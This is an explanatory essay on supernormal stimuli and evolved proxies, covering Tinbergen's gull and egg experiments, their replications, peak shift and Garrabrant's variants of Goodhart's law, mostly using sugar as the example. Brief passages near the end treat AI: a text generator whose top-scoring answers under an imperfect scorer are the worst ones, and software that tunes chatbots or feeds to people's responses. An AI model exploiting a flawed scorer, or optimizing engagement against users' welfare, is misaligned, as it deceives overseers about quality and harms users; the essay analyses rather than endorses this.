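# Supernormal stimuli: how evolved preferences fail in engineered environments, from sugar to AI companions

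## What is a supernormal stimulus, and what is an evolved proxy?

A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen found that small songbirds will leave their own pale blue, gray-flecked eggs to brood a bright blue plaster egg with black polka dots, even when it is so large that they keep sliding off and have to hop back on. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett used this result in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) to illustrate a much wider claim about human life.

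The definition compares the strength of two responses, so a stimulus can be supernormal without causing harm or fooling anyone. A person who prefers sweets to fruit, for example, can still tell them apart. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010), Barrett linked many, but not all, supernormal stimuli to problems.

### Why animals respond to signals

Natural selection preserves traits that increase reproductive fitness, the number of surviving descendants an animal leaves. Animals can't perceive their own fitness, because the result is only known generations later. A gull standing over a nest has to decide now whether to sit, based only on how the things in front of it look and feel. A desire for fitness wouldn't help it decide, but a tendency to sit on round objects does, and this produces chicks as long as the round objects in gulls' nests are eggs.

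In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) argued that innate behavior depends on a few features of a situation, which he called "sign stimuli", even when the animal senses the rest. A hen runs to the distress call of a chick behind a screen but ignores a chick that struggles in full view under a glass dome. Tinbergen did not know why the features are so few. The most likely explanation, given in a textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment*, is that genes can hardly specify the recognition of anything complex. Tinbergen limited his claim to innate behavior. Learned responses depend on far more of the detail, so applying the argument to people as well as gulls requires care.

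Nathan Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, sets out the minimum requirements for an evolved proxy. A condition E that matters to the organism must raise the probability of an internal state M, so that P(M | E) is greater than P(M | not E). Another mechanism must use M as a sign of E and start the behavior that suits E. These requirements are weak because they allow M to occur when E is absent, and the mechanism will then start the same behavior.

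Cofnas borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske about a marine bacterium that needs low-oxygen water and carries tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the pull toward geomagnetic north is also a pull downward, away from the oxygen-rich surface, so the bacterium reaches the right water by following it. The same bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere would follow the pull up to the surface. The magnetic pull is a proxy, a signal that an organism pursues because it used to accompany something else of value. The low-oxygen water is the target, the thing the proxy stood for.

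People have proxies too. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe the taste for sweetness as an if–then rule: if food tastes sweet, eat it immediately. Sweetness is the proxy, and the calories in ripe fruit were the target. The aversion to sex with siblings serves to prevent inbreeding, but it seems to depend on having grown up together and, for older siblings, on having seen one's mother care for the baby. Merely knowing that someone is a sibling appears to have little effect, Cofnas notes, and relatives who were apart from birth very often feel attracted to each other when they meet as adults.

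### Ancestral range and mismatch

A proxy may be unreliable outside the conditions in which it evolved. Its ancestral range is the set of values that organisms encountered while their response to it was evolving. For egg size, the range runs from the smallest to the largest egg that turned up in nests. Within that range, preferring bigger eggs may well have helped birds, since larger eggs are perhaps healthier, a conjecture repeated on the website Psych Web. Selection did not limit the preference beyond that range, because giant eggs never occur in nature and a bird that would have preferred them lost nothing by it.

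A preference for extremes does not by itself show that a stimulus is supernormal, because the extremes may still occur in nature. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* tested cichlid fish that shelter in empty snail shells by letting them choose among printed replicas. The most common pattern was a preference for the most exaggerated replicas, which were three standard deviations above the population mean. Shells that extreme are rare but possible in the wild, so the researchers left it to future work to test whether the fish would prefer shells larger or odder than any real snail makes.

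When an environment changes faster than a species can adapt, the result may be an evolutionary mismatch, in which a once-useful trait has become harmful. Supernormal stimuli account for only some of these mismatches, which Yong and colleagues classify by what has changed. A cue may have become stronger, as with a supernormal stimulus, or weaker, as in urban wetlands, where thinner frog choruses are less effective at prompting frogs to breed. Something else may have replaced the cue, as street lamps do for moths that navigate by the moon. Or the response may be the same as before but now cause harm, as when migrating thrushes fly into glass.

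According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as an objective. The link between roundness and a living chick was one such regularity, and it broke down when people put plaster eggs in nests.

### Fitness and welfare

A trait can be bad for its bearer by reducing reproductive fitness or by reducing welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Writers on mismatch often fail to distinguish the two.

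Contraception pulls them apart. Sexual desire is a proxy whose evolutionary target is reproduction. *The evolution of personality disorders* describes contraceptives as separating mating success from reproduction, and *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* counts the technologies that let people plan when to reproduce among the inventions that help to create mismatch. A couple who use contraception all their lives have the desire and none of the descendants. Measured by fitness, the proxy has failed completely. The couple may be much better off for it, with the intimacy they wanted, no pregnancies they did not want, and time and money for other things. (Contraception is not itself a supernormal stimulus. It exaggerates no signal; it removes a consequence.)

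Researchers have not settled which loss the word "mismatch" refers to. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, defines it by genes alone, as the case where a new environment no longer favors gene variants that used to be adaptive. *Mind the gap* describes the damage in terms of health and well-being. Yong and colleagues use both senses within a few paragraphs, describing animals that lose fitness and people who suffer from anxiety and loneliness. Cofnas objects to including harm in the definition. Mice have mechanisms for escaping from cats, and in a place without cats those mechanisms never do the job they evolved for, but the mice are much better off. Cofnas's neutral definition still counts this as a mismatch and leaves open whether it is good or bad, and for what.

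Cofnas is right that the question should stay open, however the word is used. Few people make having many descendants their aim in life. Evidence that a product leads its users to have fewer children shows that it lowers their reproductive fitness. Showing that it is bad for them requires evidence that it leaves them less healthy, less happy or further from what they care about.

### From gulls to chatbots

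Tinbergen and the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz helped found ethology, the study of animal behavior with attention to its natural setting, and shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Karl von Frisch. Accounts differ on whether Tinbergen or Lorenz named the supernormal stimulus. Psych Web credits Lorenz, who set a football-sized model egg beside a bird's nest. Barrett's 2016 encyclopedia entry, *Supernormal Stimuli*, credits Tinbergen, whose 1951 textbook, *The Study of Instinct*, has a section on the subject. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes the about two hundred models that Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends used to continue the egg research through the 1950s and 1960s.

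Barrett's 2010 book applied the term to people. It treats sugary drinks and French fries as supernormal stimuli for hunger, pornography for sexual desire, huge-eyed stuffed animals for the impulse to nurture, television for the interest in other people's company, and diatribes about menacing enemies for the impulse to defend territory. Barrett argues that animals meet such stimuli mostly when an experimenter builds them, and return to natural ones if they escape the laboratory, whereas people build their own and live among them. Barrett recommends recognizing supernormal stimuli and using self-control, with help from regulation where public health is at risk.

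In *Supernormal Stimuli*, an essay in *The Scientist* that shares its title with her book, Barrett called the concept ethology's most valuable contribution to understanding modern civilization and wrote that sociobiologists and evolutionary psychologists had failed to use it. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, however, had applied the term in 1979 to the exaggerated signals of parasites that live off another species' care. A *Wall Street Journal* reviewer called the book timely but faulted it for not weighing the costs of supernormal stimuli against their benefits.

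Some of the human examples are much better supported by measurement than others. Cofnas, drawing on Barrett, offers the suburban lawn, which is greener and more even than any grassland in the human past. Children who had never been to a savanna chose savanna from photographs as the best place to live or visit, which suggests an evolved taste for open green land. To count as a supernormal stimulus, a lawn must also attract people more strongly than a real savanna does, and that is an inference from the children's choices.

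The definition has also loosened. Barrett's encyclopedia entry refers to instinctual reactions, while *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* requires only a stronger response. Its example is chocolate, which contains sugar and fat, both rewarding, in recipes that producers have tuned for maximal effect. The looser wording suits people better, since little of their behavior resembles a gull's instinct to sit on an egg. But it also makes it easier to apply the term too broadly, to anything that sells well.

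Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, applied the idea to sweets and video games in a 2007 essay, three years before Barrett's book. Writers now apply it to chatbots that people take as friends or partners, and to pictures, videos and feeds that software generates for a particular viewer. Tinbergen varied a model, watched the animal and noted which version drew the strongest response. Software can run the same kind of test on a person many times a day.

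### Drugs and novelty

A supernormal stimulus is unusual, but it reaches the brain in the ordinary way, through the senses. Injected heroin travels in the blood to the brain and acts on receptors there, without exaggerating anything the senses detect. Unlike egg size, its effect has no ancestral range, so its pull needs a different explanation. Some products, such as sweetened alcoholic drinks, work both ways. The sweetness acts on the tongue and the alcohol acts on the brain, so we can't learn much about the effect of the sugar from evidence about the alcohol. The words, pictures and voices that an AI system produces can act only through the senses.

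Novelty is easy to confuse with supernormality because most supernormal stimuli are new. An unfamiliar object may hold attention for a while, but that interest fades with acquaintance and does not depend on any one feature being larger or brighter than usual. In Tinbergen's experiments, blue, yellow, black and white eggs were equally good at getting herring gulls to sit. When he offered an egg of normal size and shape in intense red, the gulls began to sit down, broke off to peck at it, and began again. An odd color gave a model egg no advantage in this test, and red prompted pecking that interrupted sitting. To make an egg more attractive than a real one, an experimenter has to find and exaggerate the features that brooding depends on.

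## What did the animal experiments show, and why can an exaggerated signal win?

Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at a parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot on its lower half. The parent then brings up half-digested food. Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck published the best-known experiments on this behavior in 1950. They showed newly hatched chicks a series of model gull heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. Long, narrow bills drew more pecks than normal ones. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip, which looks very little like a gull.

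Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod exaggerated what a chick sees at its first meal. A chick looking up from the nest floor sees the parent's bill as narrow and its red spot as a long streak. They thought the rod's white bands helped by adding contrast.

Experimenters offered brooding birds a choice of eggs. Tinbergen's 1951 textbook shows an oystercatcher trying to sit on a giant model egg with a normal egg beside it. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, by Ghirlanda and Enquist, describes more systematic tests that Baerends and Drent later ran on herring gulls. The researchers put two model eggs on the rim of a nest and noted which one the gull chose. Gulls consistently took the lighter of two grays, though pure white had no reliable advantage. Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles, but in a 1937 experiment by Koehler and Zagarus they preferred models with black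 speckles on white.

### Repeating the gull experiments

Textbooks often present the rod alongside the finding that chicks peck most at a red spot. The history of that finding is more complicated. When Tinbergen moved from Leiden to Oxford, he left behind some notes, data sheets and models. They ended up with the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, according to a blog post by Machteld, one of his former doctoral students. In a 2009 essay, ten Cate compared the data sheets with what Tinbergen had published over the years.

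The original test, which Tinbergen reported in 1948, used cardboard heads with patches of different colors on the bill. The chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later decided that the test had been biased against red, because the chicks had seen the red-patched model more often than any other and had had more chances to lose interest in it, so he adjusted the figures. In later accounts he presented the adjusted result as if it came from an experiment he had never done, in which every model was shown equally often.

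Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, did it for him, using replicas of the original models. They first repeated the test as Tinbergen had really run it, with extra showings of the red patch, and red again failed to come first. Then they showed all the models equally often. Red now came first, and the other models kept the same order as before. The extra showings had indeed worn out the chicks' interest in red, so Tinbergen's guess was right even though his account of the evidence was not. (Retellings of the correction have drifted too. *Taking science on faith* (2009), a blog post about the affair, reports that chicks were more likely to peck at any color other than red. The summary of the replication mentions only that black beat red.)

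The color test concerned the natural signal, so it left open whether chicks peck more at the rod than at a gull's head. In 1959, Hailman tested part of the idea on another species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*. Nine laughing gull chicks each saw five cardboard heads with different bills, in random order, for a minute each. The normal bill drew 26.8 pecks a minute and a very long, thin one drew 20.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Short and rounded bills drew about 10. Of the three gull species Hailman compared, only herring gulls pecked more at a long, thin bill than at a normal one, although the studies used different methods and chicks of different ages.

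The most thorough test of the rod itself is Ross-Smith's (2009) Cardiff doctoral thesis, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, which studied a close relative of the herring gull. Ross-Smith hatched the chicks in an incubator so that they had never seen a parent. In one experiment, 31 chicks pecked at the rod 21.7 times in 30 seconds, compared with 17.1 times at a model head in profile. Ross-Smith also made a model of the head as seen from below. If Tinbergen and Perdeck were right about the chick's first view, this model should have drawn more pecks than the profile, but it drew 16.2.

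Ross-Smith then tested 22 other chicks, adding the rod's features to the model head one at a time. The plain head drew 10.4 pecks. Making the bill thin or long hardly changed this (10.5 and 11.1), but a red bill raised it to 13.9 and three white stripes to 17.1. The complete rod drew 20.9. The four separate gains add up to 11.0 pecks, close to the whole rod's gain of 10.5. These results help explain Hailman's, since a long, thin bill without stripes has the two features that matter least.

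In a companion experiment, however, the rod had no reliable advantage over the plain head. Chicks also saw models that each had three of the rod's four features, and they pecked at the rod 22.0 times and the plain head 20.1 times. A long, thin, red bill without stripes received 14.1 pecks, fewer than the plain head. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive models in one session made the chicks peck more at everything.

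Ross-Smith's statistics support Tinbergen and Perdeck's finding that a striped red rod can draw more pecks from gull chicks than a model gull head. Tinbergen and Perdeck offered no statistics themselves, and their explanation has not held up. Ross-Smith suggests that the rod looks like food. Parents bring young chicks many worms and small fish, and chicks on the island where the work took place often eat reddish ragworms with visible segments. Earlier researchers had noticed that chicks call when they peck at model heads but are mostly quiet when they peck at rods, as if they did not take the rod for a parent. This evidence is indirect, and Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works. If the rod does look like a worm, it is more an exaggerated version of the chicks' food than of a parent's bill.

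### Selection and things that never happened

Selection can act on a response only when something in the environment triggers it, and no chick's ancestors encountered painted rods. Researchers usually trace this explanation of supernormal stimuli to Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*.

The argument depends on selection being one-sided. Suppose gulls vary in how strongly they respond to round objects of each size, and the ground near their nests is covered with pebbles smaller than eggs. A gull that sits on pebbles wastes time and loses chicks, so selection favors gulls that respond weakly to small objects. Gulls never encounter giant eggs, so selection doesn't weaken their response to large objects.

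Preferences of this kind can stay hidden until someone creates the right stimulus. Among the examples Ross-Smith describes, female least auklets, small seabirds whose males have no crest, prefer males with an artificial one. Females of the frog *Physalaemus coloradorum* prefer calls with an extra ending that no male of their species makes. In 1993, Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist found hidden preferences in simple artificial neural networks too. Networks that had adapted to recognize one set of signals also had preferences among new signals, and those preferences could then drive the signals to become more extreme.

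The absence of a penalty explains how such a preference can survive, but not why the response should get stronger beyond the ancestral range. A response that faded there would also have gone unpenalized, so something else has to explain why the preference favors exaggeration.

An animal may respond to an exaggerated signal because it carries over a preference from another activity. Females of several fish species prefer red mates, even in species whose males are not red, most likely because red marks good food. The worm explanation of the rod is another example. The response may also come from how animals tell good things from bad.

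### Peak shift

In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometers, but not at a nearby wavelength. When Hanson later tested them on a range of wavelengths, they pecked most at one they had not trained on, on the opposite side of 550 from the unrewarded light. This effect is called peak shift. After an animal learns to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one, it responds most strongly to something more extreme than the rewarded one. The closer together the two training lights were, the further the peak moved. Pigeons trained only on the rewarded light showed no shift.

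The classic explanation goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Spence in 1937. Reward creates a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and weaker for stimuli less like it. Lack of reward creates a tendency to hold back, centered on the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's behavior depends on the tendency to respond minus the tendency to hold back.

To see how this moves the peak, let x be the size of some feature, with the rewarded value at 10 and the unrewarded value at 7. Let both tendencies be bell curves with a standard deviation of 3, and let the tendency to hold back be 0.6 times as strong. The response is then

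R(x) = exp(−(x − 10)² / 18) − 0.6 · exp(−(x − 7)² / 18).

| Feature value x | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Response R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 10 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 13 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The response peaks near 11, although the animal got its rewards at 10. The first curve is flat at its peak at 10, so a small step to the right barely lowers it. The second curve is falling steeply there, so the same step considerably reduces the tendency to hold back. If the unrewarded value were 1 instead of 7, the second curve would be almost zero by 10, and the peak would shift by only about 0.06. A clear shift therefore appears only when the two stimuli are similar.

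The same reasoning can apply to inherited responses, with selection in place of training. Plovers that brooded their eggs rather than the nest lining left more offspring. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that selection therefore favored a response to whatever sets an egg apart from its background, which would explain why plovers preferred black speckles on white to brown on brown. They call this explanation provisional because the 1937 experiment did not try other patterns. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003), a later review of data from insects to humans, found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation.

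The effect can be modest. In the worked example, the best stimulus draws a response about a tenth stronger than the rewarded one does, and at 16 the response has nearly gone. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, accordingly describe peak shift as a directional but limited preference. Subtracting one bell curve from another also can't account for responses that keep rising.

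### Stronger signals, stronger responses

Ghirlanda and Enquist distinguish two ways a stimulus can change. Changing a light from green to yellow mostly makes some receptor cells in the eye respond more and others less. Making the light brighter makes all of them respond more. Their model measures how closely a new stimulus resembles a familiar one by multiplying the activity the two produce in each receptor and adding up the products. They call this sum the overlap.

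Suppose a familiar egg excites two receptors at levels of 0.4 and 0.6. Its overlap with itself is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. A brighter egg that excites them at 0.6 and 0.9 has an overlap with the familiar egg of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.78. By this measure, the brighter egg matches the familiar egg better than the familiar egg matches itself. An animal that responds more strongly to greater overlap will prefer the brighter egg, and will prefer a still brighter one even more.

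In the full model, the animal also subtracts a stimulus's overlap with things it has learned or evolved to ignore, so a more intense stimulus does not always get a stronger response. In a 1975 experiment, one group of rats was rewarded for responding to noise at 87 decibels but not at 78, and a second group got the reverse. In both groups the response rose from the unrewarded level toward the rewarded one, so the first group responded more to louder noise and the second to quieter noise. A less intense stimulus can also work better in nature. Tinbergen found in 1942 that the darker a paper female was, the more often male grayling butterflies chased it.

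According to the 2003 review, the two kinds of change give different results. When a change rearranges stimulation, the strongest response occurs close to the familiar stimulus and is not much above the response to it. When a change adds or removes intensity, the response often keeps rising across the range tested, and some new stimuli produce a considerably stronger response than the familiar one. The largest supernormal effects should therefore come from signals that someone can turn up, and sugar in food is an obvious candidate. The response can't rise forever, because a receptor has a maximum level of activity, but there may be no sign of a peak within the range that an experimenter or a manufacturer can reach.

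### Cuckoos, viruses and beer bottles

In the wild, an animal that responds to the wrong object can lose its offspring, whereas a laboratory chick that prefers a rod only wastes a few pecks. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and the young cuckoo pushes the host's eggs out. The foster parents, often reed warblers, then work hard to feed an unrelated chick. The cuckoo chick has a large, colorful mouth and calls so intensely that it sounds like a whole brood of warblers.

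Biologists often cite the cuckoo as a natural supernormal stimulus, but the evidence is mixed. Ross-Smith lists it as an example and also cites Noble and colleagues, who reported in 1999 that a young cuckoo's red mouth was not a supernormal stimulus for three common hosts. The evidence is better for the begging call, which sounds like a whole brood, but a single large chick may need that call just to get as much food as a brood would. Most of the harm to the warblers' reproductive fitness comes from losing their own eggs, which would happen however the cuckoo begged.

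Parasites can also exploit another organism's signal. Plants infected with cucumber mosaic virus give off more of the scents that attract aphids, and Mauck and colleagues found in 2010 that the aphids come even though infected plants are worse hosts. The virus benefits because aphids carry it from plant to plant.

An animal can be misled by a signal even when no one benefits from its mistake. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of an Australian jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were short, brown and studded with small glass bumps. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which a cue that once led an animal to something good now leads it to choose something bad for it. The beetles lose time and mating effort, which reduces their fitness. The report shows that the males made this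 mistake, but finding out whether bottles have reduced the number of beetles would require population counts.

The bottle may not be a supernormal stimulus. Males could make the same mistake with an object only as attractive as a female, if such objects were common enough. To show that the bottle is supernormal, someone would have to offer males a bottle and a female together and find that they prefer the bottle.

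### When exaggeration fails

Exaggeration stops working at some point for most features. Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the striped rod from 1 to 12 millimeters. Chicks pecked about 18.6 times at rods of 3 and 4.5 millimeters, 13.3 times at the thinnest and 15.7 times at the thickest. Exaggeration also stops helping when animals can't perceive the difference. Ridley, a science columnist, reports Michael Ryan's finding that female túngara frogs can tell a simple male song from an elaborate one but not an elaborate song from a very elaborate one, so a male gains nothing by making an elaborate song more elaborate.

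A stronger response can also be bad for the animal that sends the signal, which may explain why gulls haven't evolved striped bills even though white stripes make chicks peck so much. Ross-Smith points out that a chick has to stop pecking at the bill and start eating once the food appears, so a bill that held its attention too well would interfere with feeding. The red spot's color also depends on pigments from the diet, so it gives a mate information about the bird's health, which white stripes might not.

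In a model published in 2001, Holen and colleagues found that hosts keep accepting a parasitic chick only if its begging signal stays below a certain intensity. Above that level, the exaggeration reveals the parasite, and hosts can evolve to reject any chick that begs too hard.

Individual animals can also learn to respond less to artificial signals. Ten Cate and colleagues' chicks lost interest in the red patch when they saw it too often, and the cardboard bill never gave them food. In one of Ross-Smith's experiments with chicks from wild nests, the youngest pecked readily at flat cardboard heads. Heavier chicks, which were presumably older and had spent longer with real parents, pecked less at these and more at lifelike ones. But incubator chicks, which had no parent to compare the rod with, pecked at it more as they got older during their first two days.

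An animal can learn this way only if it notices that something has gone wrong. A chick that pecks at cardboard can notice because it stays hungry. A warbler feeding a cuckoo chick gets no sign of its mistake until the season is over, because the cuckoo begs, eats and grows just as the warbler's own chick would.

Evolution can correct a mistake that no individual notices, provided that animals inherit differences in how easily they are fooled and that the mistake leaves them with fewer descendants. A male beetle that ignores bottles has more time to find females, so if bottles are common for long enough, beetles should become harder to fool. This may take many generations, and the population has to survive that long. Because selection depends entirely on reproductive fitness, it would do little to weaken animals' attraction to a stimulus that made them sick or miserable only after they had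 finished raising young.

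## In what sense does a proxy fail at the extreme?

Goodhart's law describes proxies that break down when someone pursues them. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, distinguished four ways this can happen, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) later defined them more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. All four involve optimization, which here means choosing the options that score highest on the proxy or making new options that score even higher.

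### Four ways to go wrong with sugar

Regressional failure happens whenever a proxy is imperfect. Suppose a forager wants nourishing fruit and picks the sweetest. Sweet fruit tends to be nourishing, but the sweetest fruit in a basket is rarely the most nourishing. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, so the method works, but the team will play less well than its height would predict. This is the mildest kind of failure, since the sweetest fruit is still likely to be more nourishing than one picked at random.

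Causal failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the target. If ripening makes fruit both sweeter and more nourishing, sweeter fruit will tend to be more nourishing. Pouring syrup over an unripe fruit adds sweetness without the other effects of ripening. Similarly, changing students' grades does not teach them anything.

A proxy fails at the extreme when optimization pushes it beyond the range in which it tracked the target, a failure known as "extremal Goodhart". A forager who looks for sweeter fruit does well, but refined sugar is sweeter than any fruit, and people who eat too much of it become less healthy.

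Adversarial failure ("adversarial Goodhart") requires another agent with a different goal. Someone who wants the forager's fruit can make candy and offer to trade. The forager accepts because the candy tastes better than the fruit, and the candymaker gets the nutrients.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, the four kinds tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, and adversarial. A proxy that works well under weak optimization may therefore fail under strong optimization.

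Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two kinds. In "model insufficiency", a simple rule fits the familiar range but leaves out a curve in the relationship that matters only outside that range. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, wind speed relates to height differently above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The rule that more sugar is better looks like model insufficiency, because it holds only while sugar is scarce. Sweetness that comes from a laboratory instead of a plant looks like a change in regime.

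### A worked example

Garrabrant's abstract example of extremal failure is easier to follow with numbers. Let U be the amount of sugar in a food (the proxy) and V how good the food is for the person who eats it (the target). Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Only foods within a distance of 5 from the average are possible, so U² + V² can't exceed 25. This limit is there because some combinations can't exist. For instance, a food that is almost all sugar has little room for anything else.

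Without the limit, the expected value of V would be 0.8 × U however large U became. There would be regressional failure, but more sugar would always be better, which is not true with the limit.

| Sugar U | Trend 0.8 × U | Highest possible V | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
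| 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

Up to U = 3 the limit makes almost no difference. The expected V peaks at about 2.7, and from about U = 3.9 even the best possible food is below the trend. At U = 5 the food has as much sugar as possible and V is 0, no better than an average food, so strong selection for sugar undoes the whole gain from weak selection.

Someone who tried foods at random would get no warning of this. About one food in 800 has a U above 3, and fewer than one in a hundred billion has a U above 4.8. The correlation over all foods therefore stays very close to 0.8. But a manufacturer who keeps adding sugar will reach the bad region quickly.

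The bad option may also already exist in nature, provided it is rare. If one uncommon kind of fruit is all sugar and has no other nutrients, it hardly affects the correlation between sugar and other nutrients, and a forager who picks the sweetest of a few fruits will seldom eat it. But a forager who searches the whole forest for the sweetest fruit will eat only that kind.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a numerical example with the same structure. A text generator produces a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. An imperfect scoring system gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. The scores have a correlation of about 0.88 with quality, but the bad answer scores highest. A random answer has an average quality of 0.74. Choosing the top-scoring answer out of five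 raises the average to 0.84, but choosing from a hundred lowers it to 0.47, because a hundred answers usually include a bad one.

Stronger optimization does not always do damage, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the proxy as the target plus an independent error and shows that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are rare enough and the target has no upper limit, stronger selection keeps yielding more of the target, but if they are common enough, the highest values of the proxy come almost entirely from error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that further optimization may then be useless or harmful, depending on how much more common extreme errors are than extreme values of the target.

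When sweetness is a proxy for nourishment, the error is the sweetness that comes without nourishment. This error is small for the fruit in an orchard. But the artificial sweetener aspartame is about 200 times as sweet as ordinary sugars, according to John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. Once products like this exist, the sweetest thing a person can find has nearly all of its sweetness without the nourishment.

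### Was sugar ever a bad proxy?

When Garrabrant first published the four kinds, one reader objected to the use of sugar as the example of extremal failure. The reader argued that sugar was an accurate signal of calories, not a proxy for vitamins. Calories were closely tied to survival, and ancestors who came across snack cakes would have benefited from eating them. In the reader's view, the real fault is that the appetite for sugar has no limit, even though eating more of it eventually does harm.

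Suppose the net benefit of eating s units of sugar a day is s − 0.05s². For people who never get more than 2 units, the benefit rises almost in a straight line, reaching 0.95 at 1 unit and 1.8 at 2. It peaks at 10 units, falls back to zero at 20, and is −15 at 30. The thirtieth unit contains as many calories as the first but lowers the net benefit, and someone who always wants more will eat far past the peak.

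Garrabrant replied that this is what extremal failure means. People acquired their taste for sugar when it was scarce, then became so good at getting it that the taste no longer guided them well. The reader preferred to reserve Goodhart's law for cases where the signal is present without the good it used to indicate, as when artificial sweeteners provide sweetness without calories. Garrabrant accepted that not every change of environment is a Goodhart failure, but said it is one if the proxy has left its old range because people were optimizing for the proxy.

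This test separates supernormal products from some other mismatches. People made candy because they like sugar. Moths steer by street lamps and beetles try to mate with beer bottles, but nobody made the lamps or bottles to give these insects more of what they want.

The reader was also thinking of sweetness as a proxy for calories, while Garrabrant was thinking of sugar as a proxy for whatever is good for the eater. A snack cake is a very good source of calories but a poor choice for the health of someone who already eats enough. Both descriptions are correct, but they concern different failures, and each needs its own evidence.

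### Three failures to test for

A product can give people too much of a real good. Sugar still supplies energy, but the person eating it already has enough. Evidence of this failure would show that small amounts help or do no harm, while large amounts cause harm. It would also show that people eat harmful amounts when the product is freely available.

A signal can also be separated from the good it normally accompanies. A calorie-free sweetener tastes sweet but provides no energy, and a plaster egg is round but cannot hatch. Such a proxy fails even in small amounts, because the good is missing from the start. To test whether people or animals are responding to the signal, an experimenter can keep it, remove the good, and see whether they respond as before.

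Finally, a seller can shape the signal. Some of the evidence for this has to come from the seller, including what it measured while developing the product and whether it kept the best-selling versions regardless of their effect on buyers. High sales alone are not enough evidence, because people also buy a lot of things that are good for them.

These three failures can occur together or separately. A beekeeper who eats too much of the hive's honey has too much of a real good, with no seller involved. Diet soda combines two of the failures, because it tastes sweet without supplying the calories that sweetness signals, and a company has tuned its recipe. None of the three is enough by itself to make a stimulus supernormal.

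### Why the extreme suits sellers

A seller can mislead buyers without going to extremes, for example by dyeing an unripe orange the color of a ripe one. In markets, though, adversarial and extremal failure usually occur together.

Buyers choose food largely by taste, so sellers gain by improving taste, and doing that alone is often cheaper than improving nourishment as well. John and colleagues describe the same pattern in Hanoi in 1902, where French officials tried to reduce the number of rats by paying a bounty for their tails. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because people had let them go to breed, and some residents started farming rats.

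Food sellers can cheaply improve taste by turning up a signal such as sweetness. Within the ancestral range, they compete with fruit and other ordinary foods that offer the same signal. Beyond that range, a stronger signal may still draw a stronger response, so sellers often have their best opportunities where the proxy is least reliable.

Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model of this. The buyer's measure is M = G + X, where G is what the buyer wants and X is everything else that raises the measure. The seller favors products in which X and profit are both high. When buyers pick products with a high M, they tend to pick those with a high X, which are also the profitable ones. The seller needs only weak pressure, because the buyers do the rest of the selecting. It is also easier for the seller to rig the few options at the extreme than to rig all of them.

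Sellers don't have to plan this. A bakery that keeps whichever recipes sell best will drift toward them even if no one knows why they sell. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Braganza (2022) argues that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors.

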